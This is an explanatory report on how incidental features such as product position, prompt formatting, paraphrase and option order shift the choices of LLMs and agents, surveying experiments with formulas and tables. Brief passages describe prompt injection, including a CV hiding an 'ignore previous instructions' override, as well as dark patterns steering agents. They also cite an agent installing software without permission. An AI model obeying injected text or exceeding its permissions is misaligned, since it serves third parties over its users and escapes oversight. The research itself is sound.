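# How harmless details of an environment mislead AI agents when nobody is attacking

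## What does it mean to mislead an agent when nobody is attacking it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a goal set by a user. People use agents to shop, write software, answer email and search the web. While working, an agent reads web pages, files, messages, error reports and lists of options that the user did not write, and these make up its environment. Security researchers have mostly studied what happens when someone plants something harmful in that environment. But an agent's behaviour can also change because of features that nobody planted and that are irrelevant to the task, such as which product is listed first on a page.

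### How an agent works

*Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent as running in a two-step loop. At time *t*, the model takes in the goal *g* and the current state of the environment *s*ₜ (a screenshot, say) and picks an action *a*ₜ. The action changes the environment to its next state *s*ₜ₊₁, and the loop starts again.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe a coding agent's run as one growing sequence. It begins with the instructions and the user's request, followed by the model's first response, whatever the tool returned, the second response, and so on. Every later choice depends on everything earlier in the sequence, which includes both trusted instructions and outside data. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that the same layers of the network process both, and that no hard boundary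 inside the model separates an instruction from a piece of information.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads during its work, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a job applicant who adds hidden text to a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate.

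David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the problem arises because a language model only ever predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Anything in that text can in principle affect the prediction, including things that should not, so a model can be misled without an attacker.

### Three conditions

Call a feature of the environment *incidental* if it should not affect the right action. The position of an option in a list is usually incidental, and so is the layout of a page. An incidental feature misleads an agent without any attack when three conditions hold:

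1. Nobody intends to influence the agent.
2. The feature should not change the right action.
3. The agent's behaviour changes anyway.

The first condition concerns people and their purposes, the second concerns the task, and only an experiment can establish the third. The resulting failure is called *unintentional steering* in this report.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a good stapler and says nothing more. The agent opens a shop's results page and finds eight staplers in two rows of four. If the page showed the same staplers, with the same prices and ratings, in a different order, the right purchase would stay the same. If two staplers are equally good, the agent may buy either, but their positions on the page should not affect which one it chooses.

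Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, ran this experiment in a mock shop, with staplers, toothpaste, washing machines and five other kinds of product. They shuffled the positions at random, and they also varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice, to the results. It gives each product *j* a score *U*ⱼ, which adds up the contributions of its position, price, rating and so on, and it turns the scores into probabilities:

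P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ)

When all eight products are identical, every term except those for position cancels. If position did not matter, each square would have a 12.5% chance of being chosen. For Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, the fitted terms give a 4.5% chance for the bottom right corner and about 27% for the second square of the top row.

Real shops tend to put popular or relevant goods first, so a shopper with no other information could reasonably rely on position. Whether the second condition holds therefore depends on the setting. That justification seems weak here, because the agent could see prices, ratings and review counts, and the position effects largely persisted when a prompt told it to ignore position. Claude Sonnet 4 also preferred the two middle columns to the first, which is hard to explain by any sensible belief about how shops rank their goods.

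### Relevant news and missing skill

Many changes in an agent's environment should change its behaviour. In the same experiment, raising a product's rating by 0.1 stars increased its chance of being selected by Claude Sonnet 4 from 10% to 15.4%, as a shopper would want. Adding an "Overall Pick" badge increased it from the same baseline to 24.3%. It is less clear that a shopper would want this, because a shop's endorsement plausibly carries some information about quality, but perhaps not enough to justify so large an increase.

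With wording, too, it can be hard to tell whether an agent is responding to new information or to its presentation. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) therefore separates sales text that adds a fact from sales text that rephrases one. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" gives the agent a new fact, if it is true. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" give the same fact in two forms. If replacing one of these forms with the other changes the agent's choice, only the presentation can be responsible. If adding the customer count changes the choice, information and presentation may both have contributed.

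An agent can also fail because it lacks the skill for the task. Ma and colleagues tested agents on screens that contained useful material alongside distractions, and sorted each action as correct, distracted (it followed the irrelevant material) or invalid (it matched nothing the screen allowed). SeeClick, a model that specialises in operating screens, followed a distracting pop-up box in only 2% of cases, but 91% of its actions were invalid, so the low figure reflected a lack of skill rather than resistance to distraction. When the researchers gave it a list of the available actions, invalid actions fell to 9%, correct ones rose to 78%, and distracted ones rose to 12%.

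A cleaner way to rule out missing skill is to remove the suspect feature and rerun the task, as *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) did for manipulative web pages. Every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks on copies without the manipulative elements, so inability to use a website cannot explain the failures on the originals.

### Why one run of each version is not enough

Agents vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve agent setups ten times on 500 software repair tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten identical runs, depending on the setup. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which in theory makes the model always pick the most likely token, because hardware rounding and the way a server groups requests still introduce tiny differences. Runs often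 diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the gap then grew because each step builds on the last.

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, which total scores don't show. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts. On a different set of tasks, which included estimating redshifts, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in agents' scores to noise between runs rather than to how the researchers configured the agents.

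So suppose the agent buys the blue stapler from the first page and the red one from the shuffled page. This shows very little. If the agent is simply undecided between the two, a pair of runs on the *same* page would disagree half the time. The quantity of interest is a difference between two rates,

Δ = P(*a* | *g*, *s*) − P(*a* | *g*, *s*′),

where *a* is the action, *g* the goal, and *s* and *s*′ two environments that differ only in the incidental feature. Estimating it takes many runs of each version. With *n* independent runs of each and a true rate *p*, the standard error of the measured difference is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of one half, that is about 22 percentage points with ten runs of each version, and 5 points with two hundred.

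Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, show how far a study could go wrong by skipping this step. They gave twelve models ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers for each combination of model and prompt. Differences between prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Repeated sampling of the same model with the same prompt accounted for 34% of the variance in number, so a study that counted the ideas in one answer per prompt would mostly have measured chance.

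Averaging results over the order of the options can hide an agent's bias toward one position. Buecheler and colleagues put each product first in half of their trials, so that position could not favour either. But an agent that always takes the first option will then choose each product exactly 50% of the time, which looks like indifference. A test of unintentional steering therefore has to report the results for each order as well as the average.

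### Two axes: intent and location

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) analyses an incident in which a laboratory's agent installed software without permission. The paper sorts failures by whether the trigger is hostile and whether it lies in the user's request or in the environment. Earlier taxonomies of AI failure also separated failures with intent from failures without it. Adding the second distinction isolates the subject of this report, which is failures triggered by something in the environment that isn't hostile.

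| | In the user's request | In the environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile** | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
| **Not hostile** | Sycophancy | Unintentional steering |

In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get past the model's safety training. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes prompt injection to a third party, who is neither the user nor the AI. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put what a user seems to want ahead of accuracy or safety, and it can occur without anyone having bad intent. Sensitivity to the harmless wording of a request belongs in the same category as sycophancy, though the three conditions also apply to it if "environment" includes the prompt.

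Cuadros and Maiga call the fourth cell "ambient persuasion" and define it mostly by what it excludes. Nobody wrote the content to manipulate the agent, it did not arrive through a security hole, the user did not push for the action, and the author was writing for human readers. The term covers only cases that end in an action nobody authorised. Unintentional steering is broader because it also includes an agent that buys the stapler in the top row.

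They warn that real incidents may fall into more than one cell. The location axis is also complicated, because a command found in outside material is not always an attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) argues that indirect prompt injection requires such a command, but that the command is an attack only if its source lacks the authority to give it. If a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a manual, the commands in the manual are part of the task.

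### The mixed cases

Advertising is hard to classify by intent because an advertiser means to influence someone, but usually a person rather than an agent. In *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) found that agents booking travel neither ignored advertisements nor systematically avoided them, and responded mainly to keywords and structured data such as prices. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) tested agents on a copy of a news site and found that they ignored purely visual appeals and clicked on banners only when the page's code marked a button or included an off-screen text label. Much of the effect on the agents therefore came from details of the code that have little to do with how advertisements persuade people. Anthropic also lists advertisements among the places where an attacker can hide instructions for a browsing agent.

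Dark patterns are a harder case. These are page designs that trick people into something they did not want, such as a pre-ticked box for premium shipping. Cuvin and colleagues include intent to deceive in the definition, which separates dark patterns from clumsy design and ordinary advertising. On 600 generated pages, the patterns steered agents in 60% to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for people. A language model built these patterns from published descriptions of dark patterns, and the researchers stopped after one round of generating and testing to avoid fitting the patterns to an agent's behaviour. Another 100 patterns, taken from real websites, worked on agents in 55% to 71% of attempts.

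On a strict reading, a dark pattern built for human customers meets the first condition, because nobody aimed it at the agent, but it often fails the second. For example, a pre-ticked box that adds to the bill is hardly an incidental feature, and the agent should untick it. Results on dark patterns are good evidence that designs aimed at people also influence agents, but weaker evidence about harmless features.

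The intent behind a page can also change while the page looks much the same. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, without inventing features, and the products gained between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points of market share on average, depending on the buying model. Such a description is meant to influence the agent, but it may read like any other sales copy. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the manipulation that fraudsters use on people, and spotting one becomes as hard as spotting a lie. One example, an email disguised as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, worked in half of the tests. An investigator may later discover what the writer intended, but the agent often cannot tell from the text.

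Ordinary errors fall outside the strict definition for another reason. When a command fails because a file is missing or the system denies access, nobody is trying to influence the agent, but the message is relevant to the task, and a competent agent should do something different next. The error should not change what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that is denied access should look for another permitted route or ask the user, not seek administrator privileges. Such cases belong to a wider sense of unintentional steering, which keeps the first condition and relaxes the second. The event may be a good reason for the agent to change its next step, but it does not justify the step the agent took.

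## How much do wording and formatting change a model's answers?

In the simplest experiments on incidental features, researchers give a language model a question with a known answer, change the form of the prompt without changing its meaning, and ask again. The model uses no tools and reads no web pages. Its prompt sensitivity is how much its output changes between versions of the prompt. These experiments are relevant to agents because much of what an agent reads also reaches the model as text, so if a misplaced colon in a prompt can change an answer, one in a file might change what the agent does.

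According to published estimates, changes in wording and formatting can shift a model's accuracy by anywhere from less than one percentage point to almost ninety. Much of the variation between estimates comes from how researchers score the answers.

### Colons, capitals and spaces

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied formatting details that almost anyone would call meaningless. They treated a prompt as a series of fields, such as "Passage: (text)" and "Answer: (text)", each with a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and the text itself. They then used a small grammar to generate variants by changing the separators, the spacing between fields, the capitalisation of the descriptors and the numbering of options (letters or Roman numerals, for example), without paraphrasing anything.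 They took these formatting choices from prompts that people actually write, because they wanted formats that a user with no hostile purpose might choose.

They measured the spread, which is the accuracy of a model under its best format minus its accuracy under its worst. Finding it by brute force is expensive, since 320 formats and 2,500 questions make 800,000 evaluations for a single task. They therefore treated the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts:

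1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its true accuracy, which starts out wide.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
3. Test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions.
4. Update that format's distribution with the results, and repeat.

This method, known as Thompson sampling, soon tests mostly the promising formats, because a poor format rarely produces the highest draw. Half of the evaluations go to finding the best format, and the other half go to finding the worst, by testing the format with the lowest draw instead of the highest. The method estimated the spread to within 2 points, using 5% of the evaluations that brute force would need.

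The study covered three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With only ten random formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The paper's best-known figure is a gap of 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, but a wider search over 320 formats found one of 87.6 points for LLaMA-2-70B. In that search, the median gap was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5.

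In one task, the model had to sort passages by the kind of stereotype they contained. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among the four labels would score about 25%, so the colons seem to have pushed the model towards wrong labels rather than made its answers random.

These differences are between the extremes a search found, and an ordinary user would rarely meet both. A single small change, such as a different separator, is closer to everyday experience. Such a change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 11% of cases when the researchers scored answers by ranking the model's probabilities for the options, and in 24% of cases when they scored them by checking whether the output began with the expected answer.

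A user can't easily learn which formats are safe. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another. Sclar and colleagues also looked at sequences of three formats, each one small change away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily in about a third of the sequences, as it would if the order were random. Paraphrasing has similar effects in older models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Mizrahi and colleagues of 20 models on 39 tasks, in which paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking. It also cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

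### The case that the scoring is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They find the reported sensitivity odd because developers train models on instructions in many different formats.

A common way to score multiple-choice tests is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and take the highest, without having the model write an answer. If the prompt asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", the model is about to write "I", and the probability of "A" or "B" at that point may reveal little about its eventual choice. On tests with written answers, a program may count the words shared with a reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference is "50 years". In both cases, a new prompt can change the form of a correct answer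 and cause the program to record an error.

To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), with twelve prompt templates for each. They marked the answers twice, once with the usual rules and once with another language model as judge. The judge saw the question and decided whether the model's reply matched the reference answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual scoring rules, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the model judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The rankings of four open models also varied less from template to template, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

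Several checks support this explanation. The usual marking program for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, already recognises equivalent expressions, and rankings on that set were about equally stable under both methods. So the remedy is accurate marking, which need not involve a language model. Human annotators marked 3,600 of the answers, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. The standard deviation also fell for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 0.14 to 0.02, so the low figures do not simply reflect better models.

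This is strong evidence that the early studies overstated the problem. Sclar and colleagues used the same two kinds of scoring. But Hua and colleagues used their own templates and did not rerun the earlier formats, so nobody can say how much of the 87.6-point gap would remain with better scoring.

Even Hua and colleagues' results show some sensitivity to the prompt template. When a model judged the answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rankings of the four open models had an average correlation of only 0.50 across templates. The correlation for all seven models was 0.90, but that group includes stronger commercial models, which are easier to tell apart from the rest.

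Some formatting mistakes that cause only a measurement error in a rigidly marked exam would be real errors for an agent. A person reading a reply can overlook a stray word or a missing bracket, but a command line will reject a command with the same mistake. If a harmless change in the prompt causes an agent to write its command in the wrong form, the task may fail even though the model had the right answer.

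### Typos, padding and paraphrase in newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes on more recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, both from 2025. It counts a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. A language model checked 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest kinds of change and found only five that broke this rule.

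The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most damaging change of each type. The figures are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% and GPT-5 scored 74.0% without any changes.

| Type of change | Examples | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
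| Added context | A persona, an emotional phrase, an explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | Different words or sentence structure | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These losses are far smaller than the gaps of 2023, and some changes helped. Padding the prompt with spaces raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 1.5 points. The word-level changes were also rather severe. The typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of being misspelt, which is worse than most users' typing. The low figure for paraphrase may slightly understate the loss, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and a language model's rewording may make a question more standard and so easier.

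Romanou and colleagues also ranked six open-weight models, which anyone can download, before and after each change. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. A ranking counted as altered even if only two models with nearly equal scores swapped places, so the high percentage doesn't necessarily mean that scores changed much. The comparison did not include the commercial models.

The way the study marked answers limits what it can establish. The models could reason freely, but the program read only a letter inside an answer tag, so a correct answer in the wrong form counted as an error. Hua and colleagues criticise this kind of marking, and it seems to have affected the results. In the main results, typos, missing small words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points. In a separate analysis that excluded questions where the program could not extract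 an answer, the same three changes lowered it by an average of 2.8 points. The two analyses also differ in other ways, including the prompts, so unreadable answers may not explain the whole difference.

GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so its results are weak evidence of how it would do with more time to think. The researchers ran each version of each question only once, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the wording from chance.

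Better marking would not remove every failure. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level changes cut the score of the open model Qwen-32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the broken words from the prompt into its code, which then failed to run. These changes may not count as incidental, since the spelling of a name matters in code, but a coding agent that reads a garbled file could fail in the same way.

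### How much of the variation comes from the prompt?

A model gets some questions wrong because they are hard, and others because of how someone has phrased them. Brittlebench separates these with a variance decomposition. Let *Y*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly under wording *j*, and 0 if it does not. Let *p*ᵢ be the average for question *i* over all its wordings, and *p̄* the average over everything. Each result then differs from the overall average for two reasons:

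*Y*ᵢⱼ − *p̄* = (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*) + (*Y*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)

The first bracket is large when a question is unusually easy or hard. The second is large when the wording matters for that question. To get the variance, square both sides and average over all questions and wordings. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because for any one question the differences *Y*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ add up to zero. And because *Y*ᵢⱼ is always 0 or 1, the average of (*Y*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)² for question *i* is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). With *n* questions, this leaves

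Var(*Y*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)² + (1/*n*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The first term is the variance due to question difficulty, and the second is the variance due to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues sum each term over the benchmarks, then define a model's brittleness as the second sum divided by the total of both sums.

For example, a model answers two questions, each worded four ways. It gets the first right under all four wordings and the second right under two. It is right six times out of eight, so *p̄* = 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The averages for the two questions are 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 away from *p̄*, so the difficulty term is 0.25² = 0.0625. The prompt term is the average of the variances within each question, which are 0 for the first question and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second, so it is 0.125. The prompt therefore accounts for two thirds of the variance.

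On this measure, the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. But the prompt can account for a large share of the variance while changing very few answers. Suppose a model answers 99 out of 100 questions correctly under all four wordings of the prompt, and the last question correctly under only two. The total variance is then about 0.005, and the prompt accounts for half of it, even though 99% of the answers never change. The brittleness score therefore has to be read alongside the model's accuracy and the number of answers that change.

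### Wording or chance?

The second problem is that the score can count chance variation as an effect of the prompt. Suppose that in the two-question example the model was guessing on the harder question and would have been right half the time whatever the wording. It could easily have produced the same four results, and the decomposition would still attribute two thirds of the variance to the prompt. With repeated runs, a third term could capture the variation between identical prompts. Romanou and colleagues had only one run, so they describe their prompt term as an upper bound. They set the temperature of Claude Opus 4.5 to zero, but a model's answers can still vary between runs at that setting, as *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) also notes.

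Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured the noise directly. They studied language models that act as judges of other models' output, as in Hua and colleagues' experiment. Each of 25 judges assessed the same item under two wordings of the instruction, and twice under each wording. One pair read, in part, "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and both asked for a yes or a no. The effect of wording is then

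Δ = (agreement between the two wordings) − (agreement between two runs of the same wording)

A negative value means that rewording changes more verdicts than chance does. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict on 99.0% of factual statements when it saw the same wording twice, and on 96.0% when the wording changed, a drop of 3 points. When it rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, agreement fell from 91.6% to 73.6%, a drop of 18 points. Across judges, the average drop was 5.7 points for factual accuracy and 18.1 for coherence. The drops were smaller for choosing the more relevant of two passages (3.4 points) and the better of two replies (4.5 points). These two did not clearly exceed the researchers' threshold of 2 points once the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same company.

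Here the judges chose from a short fixed list of labels, so rigid scoring can hardly explain the result. Bellibatlu and colleagues present it as a reply to Hua and colleagues, whose argument depends on a model judge. The reply only partly succeeds, because Hua and colleagues' judge checks answers against a reference, which is easier than rating coherence, and human annotators confirmed its judgments. Still, the result shows that harmless rewording can change a recent model's decisions more than chance would.

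The main doubt is whether the rewordings are harmless. Nobody independent checked that the forty pairs of instructions require the same judgement, and a slight shift in what counts as a "4" could explain some of the effect on ratings. A similar doubt applies to *When Stability Fails* (2026), which reports that models asked to pick the top 20 genes from identical data sometimes chose very different sets under two similar prompts, even though each prompt gave highly stable results when repeated. Chance cannot explain this, but the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the change may have been justified.

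The effect can almost vanish on easier questions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) posed 20 short factual questions in three framings each, such as a neutral version, one with a promised reward and one with a threat. The leading models' answers stayed highly consistent. A model that firmly knows an answer seems to give it regardless of wording, but wording can matter more when the model is undecided or the task calls for judgement.

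### Stable averages and unstable answers

The two sides of this dispute are partly measuring different things. Hua and colleagues calculate a model's accuracy under each template and ask how much that *average* moves. Brittlebench and *JudgeSense* ask how often *individual* answers change. An average can stay perfectly still while the answers beneath it flip:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
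|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Question B | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The standard deviation of accuracy across wordings is zero, so this model is correctly described as completely insensitive to the prompt by Hua and colleagues' measure. The variance decomposition also correctly attributes all of the variance to the prompt, because both questions have the same average and the difficulty term is therefore zero.

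Hua and colleagues' own data show a milder version of this. Their human annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all twelve templates. The model was always right or always wrong on only 52% of the questions. The figure was 86% for ARC-Challenge and 73% over all six benchmarks, some of which were run with a different model. These figures also count a question as consistent if the model moved from one wrong answer to another.

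Requiring twelve identical results is a strict test, though, and the 52% figure makes the model sound more erratic than it was. A model with a 95% chance of answering correctly under each wording, independently of the others, would get all twelve right only 54% of the time. It is fairer to ask how often two wordings disagree. Hua and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.67 for these questions. That implies that two randomly chosen templates gave different results on at most one question in six, which is much less alarming than 48% but not negligible.

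Models and prompts that give less stable answers also tend to be less accurate. In *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) altered parts of each input and recorded how often a model gave an answer other than its most common one. Across models and prompts, this rate had a correlation of −0.88 with accuracy. Some of the alterations may have changed the input's meaning, so the result concerns instability in general, not just instability under harmless changes. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) similarly finds, across 132,000 prompt variants, that better-performing prompts give more stable outputs.

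The average is a reasonable measure for someone comparing two models on thousands of questions, since a lucky wording on one question makes up for an unlucky wording on another. But an agent's user makes one request, in one wording, and the agent acts on it. If that wording leads the agent to refund the wrong booking, the user is no better off because the same wording would have helped another customer.

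An agent also makes many decisions during a task, so an irrelevant detail that rarely changes any one decision can still affect a large share of tasks. If the detail has a 1% chance of changing each decision, independently of the others, the chance that it changes at least one of 50 decisions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Many of those changes would be harmless, and the agent could correct others.

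*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, in which the agent could issue refunds or change bookings. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of the instructions for each task. Some models were considerably more sensitive to paraphrasing than others, and the latest models were generally only modestly better. The researchers divided the success rate on the paraphrased tasks by the success rate on the originals. Because new failures on some tasks could cancel out new successes on others, this measure may understate how often rewording changed the result for an individual user.

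Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. A programmer who reviews each suggestion from a coding assistant can catch an odd answer caused by odd phrasing. Nobody reviews an unattended agent's work this way, so a 90% success rate that would be acceptable for an assistant may be too low for the agent.

They also changed the agents' environment by renaming fields and reformatting dates and the data that tools returned. This made little difference to most models. The changes were limited, and the measure was again an average, but for these agents the wording of the request seems to have mattered more than the formatting of what they read while working.

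## Does the order of options change what an agent chooses?

An agent that books a hotel or picks a tool usually chooses from a list. Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place in the list. Researchers first studied it in language models with multiple-choice tests, where moving the right answer from A to D should make no difference.

### Letters and places

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original places. Moving every right answer to A raised its score to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo ranged from 60.9% with every right answer at D to 74.2% with every right answer at C. When every right answer was at A, LLaMA-30B outscored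 GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is normally much stronger.

A model might do this because it favours the letter "A", or because it favours whatever comes first. An ordinary test can't separate the two, since A always comes first. Zheng and colleagues separated them with two changes to the prompt:

1. They shuffled the letters, so that the options might run B, D, A, C. Any letter could now stand in any place, so a remaining preference for certain letters could not be a preference for certain places.
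2. They removed the letters and asked for the text of the answer. A preference for a letter then had nothing to act on, and any bias left over had to come from the place.

An unbiased model should do about equally well whether the right answer is A, B, C or D, so the standard deviation of its accuracy across these four groups of questions measures the bias. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points normally, 5.1 with the option letters shuffled and 1.0 with the letters removed. Most of this model's bias therefore came from the letters.

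Two other models, LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, kept a pronounced bias after the researchers removed the letters. In Llama-2-70B the bias grew slightly on two of the three tests, perhaps because a preference for certain letters had been offsetting a preference for certain positions. The comparison is also imperfect for the open models, because without letters the researchers had to get answers in a different way, by comparing the probability of each option's full text, which usually lowered accuracy.

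### How PriDe removes the bias

The same paper proposes a correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is the product of two things, a fixed liking for that letter and a real belief about the option printed next to it:

P_observed(letter *i*) ∝ P_prior(letter *i*) × P_belief(option next to letter *i*)

The prior is what has to go. PriDe estimates it as follows:

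1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%. With *n* options, ask each question *n* times, rotating the options so that each one appears once next to every letter.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every option has now stood next to every letter, so the beliefs add the same amount to each letter's average. Any difference between the averages comes from the prior.
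3. Turn these averages back into probabilities that sum to one, and average them over the sample.
4. Ask each remaining question only once, divide the probability of each letter by its prior, and rescale.

Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives A 80% and B 20%. After the options swap places, it gives each letter 50%. Averaging the logarithms of each letter's two probabilities and converting back gives √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63 for A and √(0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32 for B. The ratio is two to one, so the prior is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. On the next question, the model gives A 60% and B 40%. Dividing by the prior yields 0.9 and 1.2, which rescale to 43% and 57%, so the answer changes from A to B.

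PriDe does not require the right answers. It also does not separate a model's preference for certain letters from its preference for certain positions, because in an ordinary test each letter always appears in the same position, and dividing by the prior removes both preferences. The method relies mainly on the prior being roughly the same from question to question. This held up fairly well. Estimates from 2% of the questions resembled those from 20%, and a prior estimated on one subject usually worked on another, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different.

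PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence. The bias therefore seems to decide the answer mainly when confidence is low, and the experiments on agents show the same pattern.

PriDe would be hard to use on an agent. It requires the probability of each option, which GPT-3.5-Turbo did not provide, so the researchers estimated it from 100 sampled answers. An agent may also take many steps before it chooses, and repeating them for every rotation of the options would take a lot of computation.

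### Eight products in a grid

Products on a shop's page usually have no letters, so only their places can matter. In ACES, the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues, the agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four. The researchers generated 500 randomised pages for each kind of product. In full, the conditional logit that they fitted gives product *j* on page *i* the score

*U*ᵢⱼ = β_pos · *x*ᵢⱼ + Σ β_tag · *tag*ᵢⱼ + β_price · ln(price*ᵢⱼ*) + β_rating · rating*ᵢⱼ* + β_reviews · ln(reviews*ᵢⱼ*) + θⱼ + εᵢⱼ

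- *x*ᵢⱼ records the position. The top row has a coefficient, and so does each of the first three columns. The bottom row and the fourth column are the baseline and count as zero.
- *tag*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the product carries a given badge and 0 if not. The badges are "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a warning that few are left.
- Price and number of reviews enter as logarithms, so a 10% price rise has the same effect on a tube of toothpaste as on a washing machine. The rating enters as it stands.
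- θⱼ covers everything about the product that stays the same from page to page, such as its brand and photograph.
- εᵢⱼ is random noise. Its assumed distribution (type I extreme value) is what makes the choice probabilities proportional to exp(*U*), where *U* is the score without the noise.

Products were placed at random, so the position coefficients cannot simply reflect better products appearing in better places. The table gives the coefficients for position and price, and the shares they imply for the best and worst squares if all eight products were identical.

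| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Column 1 | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Column 2 | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Column 3 | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| ln(price) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Best square | 27% (top, column 2) | 37% (top, column 1) | 20% (top, column 3) |
| Worst square | 3% (bottom, column 1) | 4% (bottom, column 3) | 6% (bottom, column 2) |

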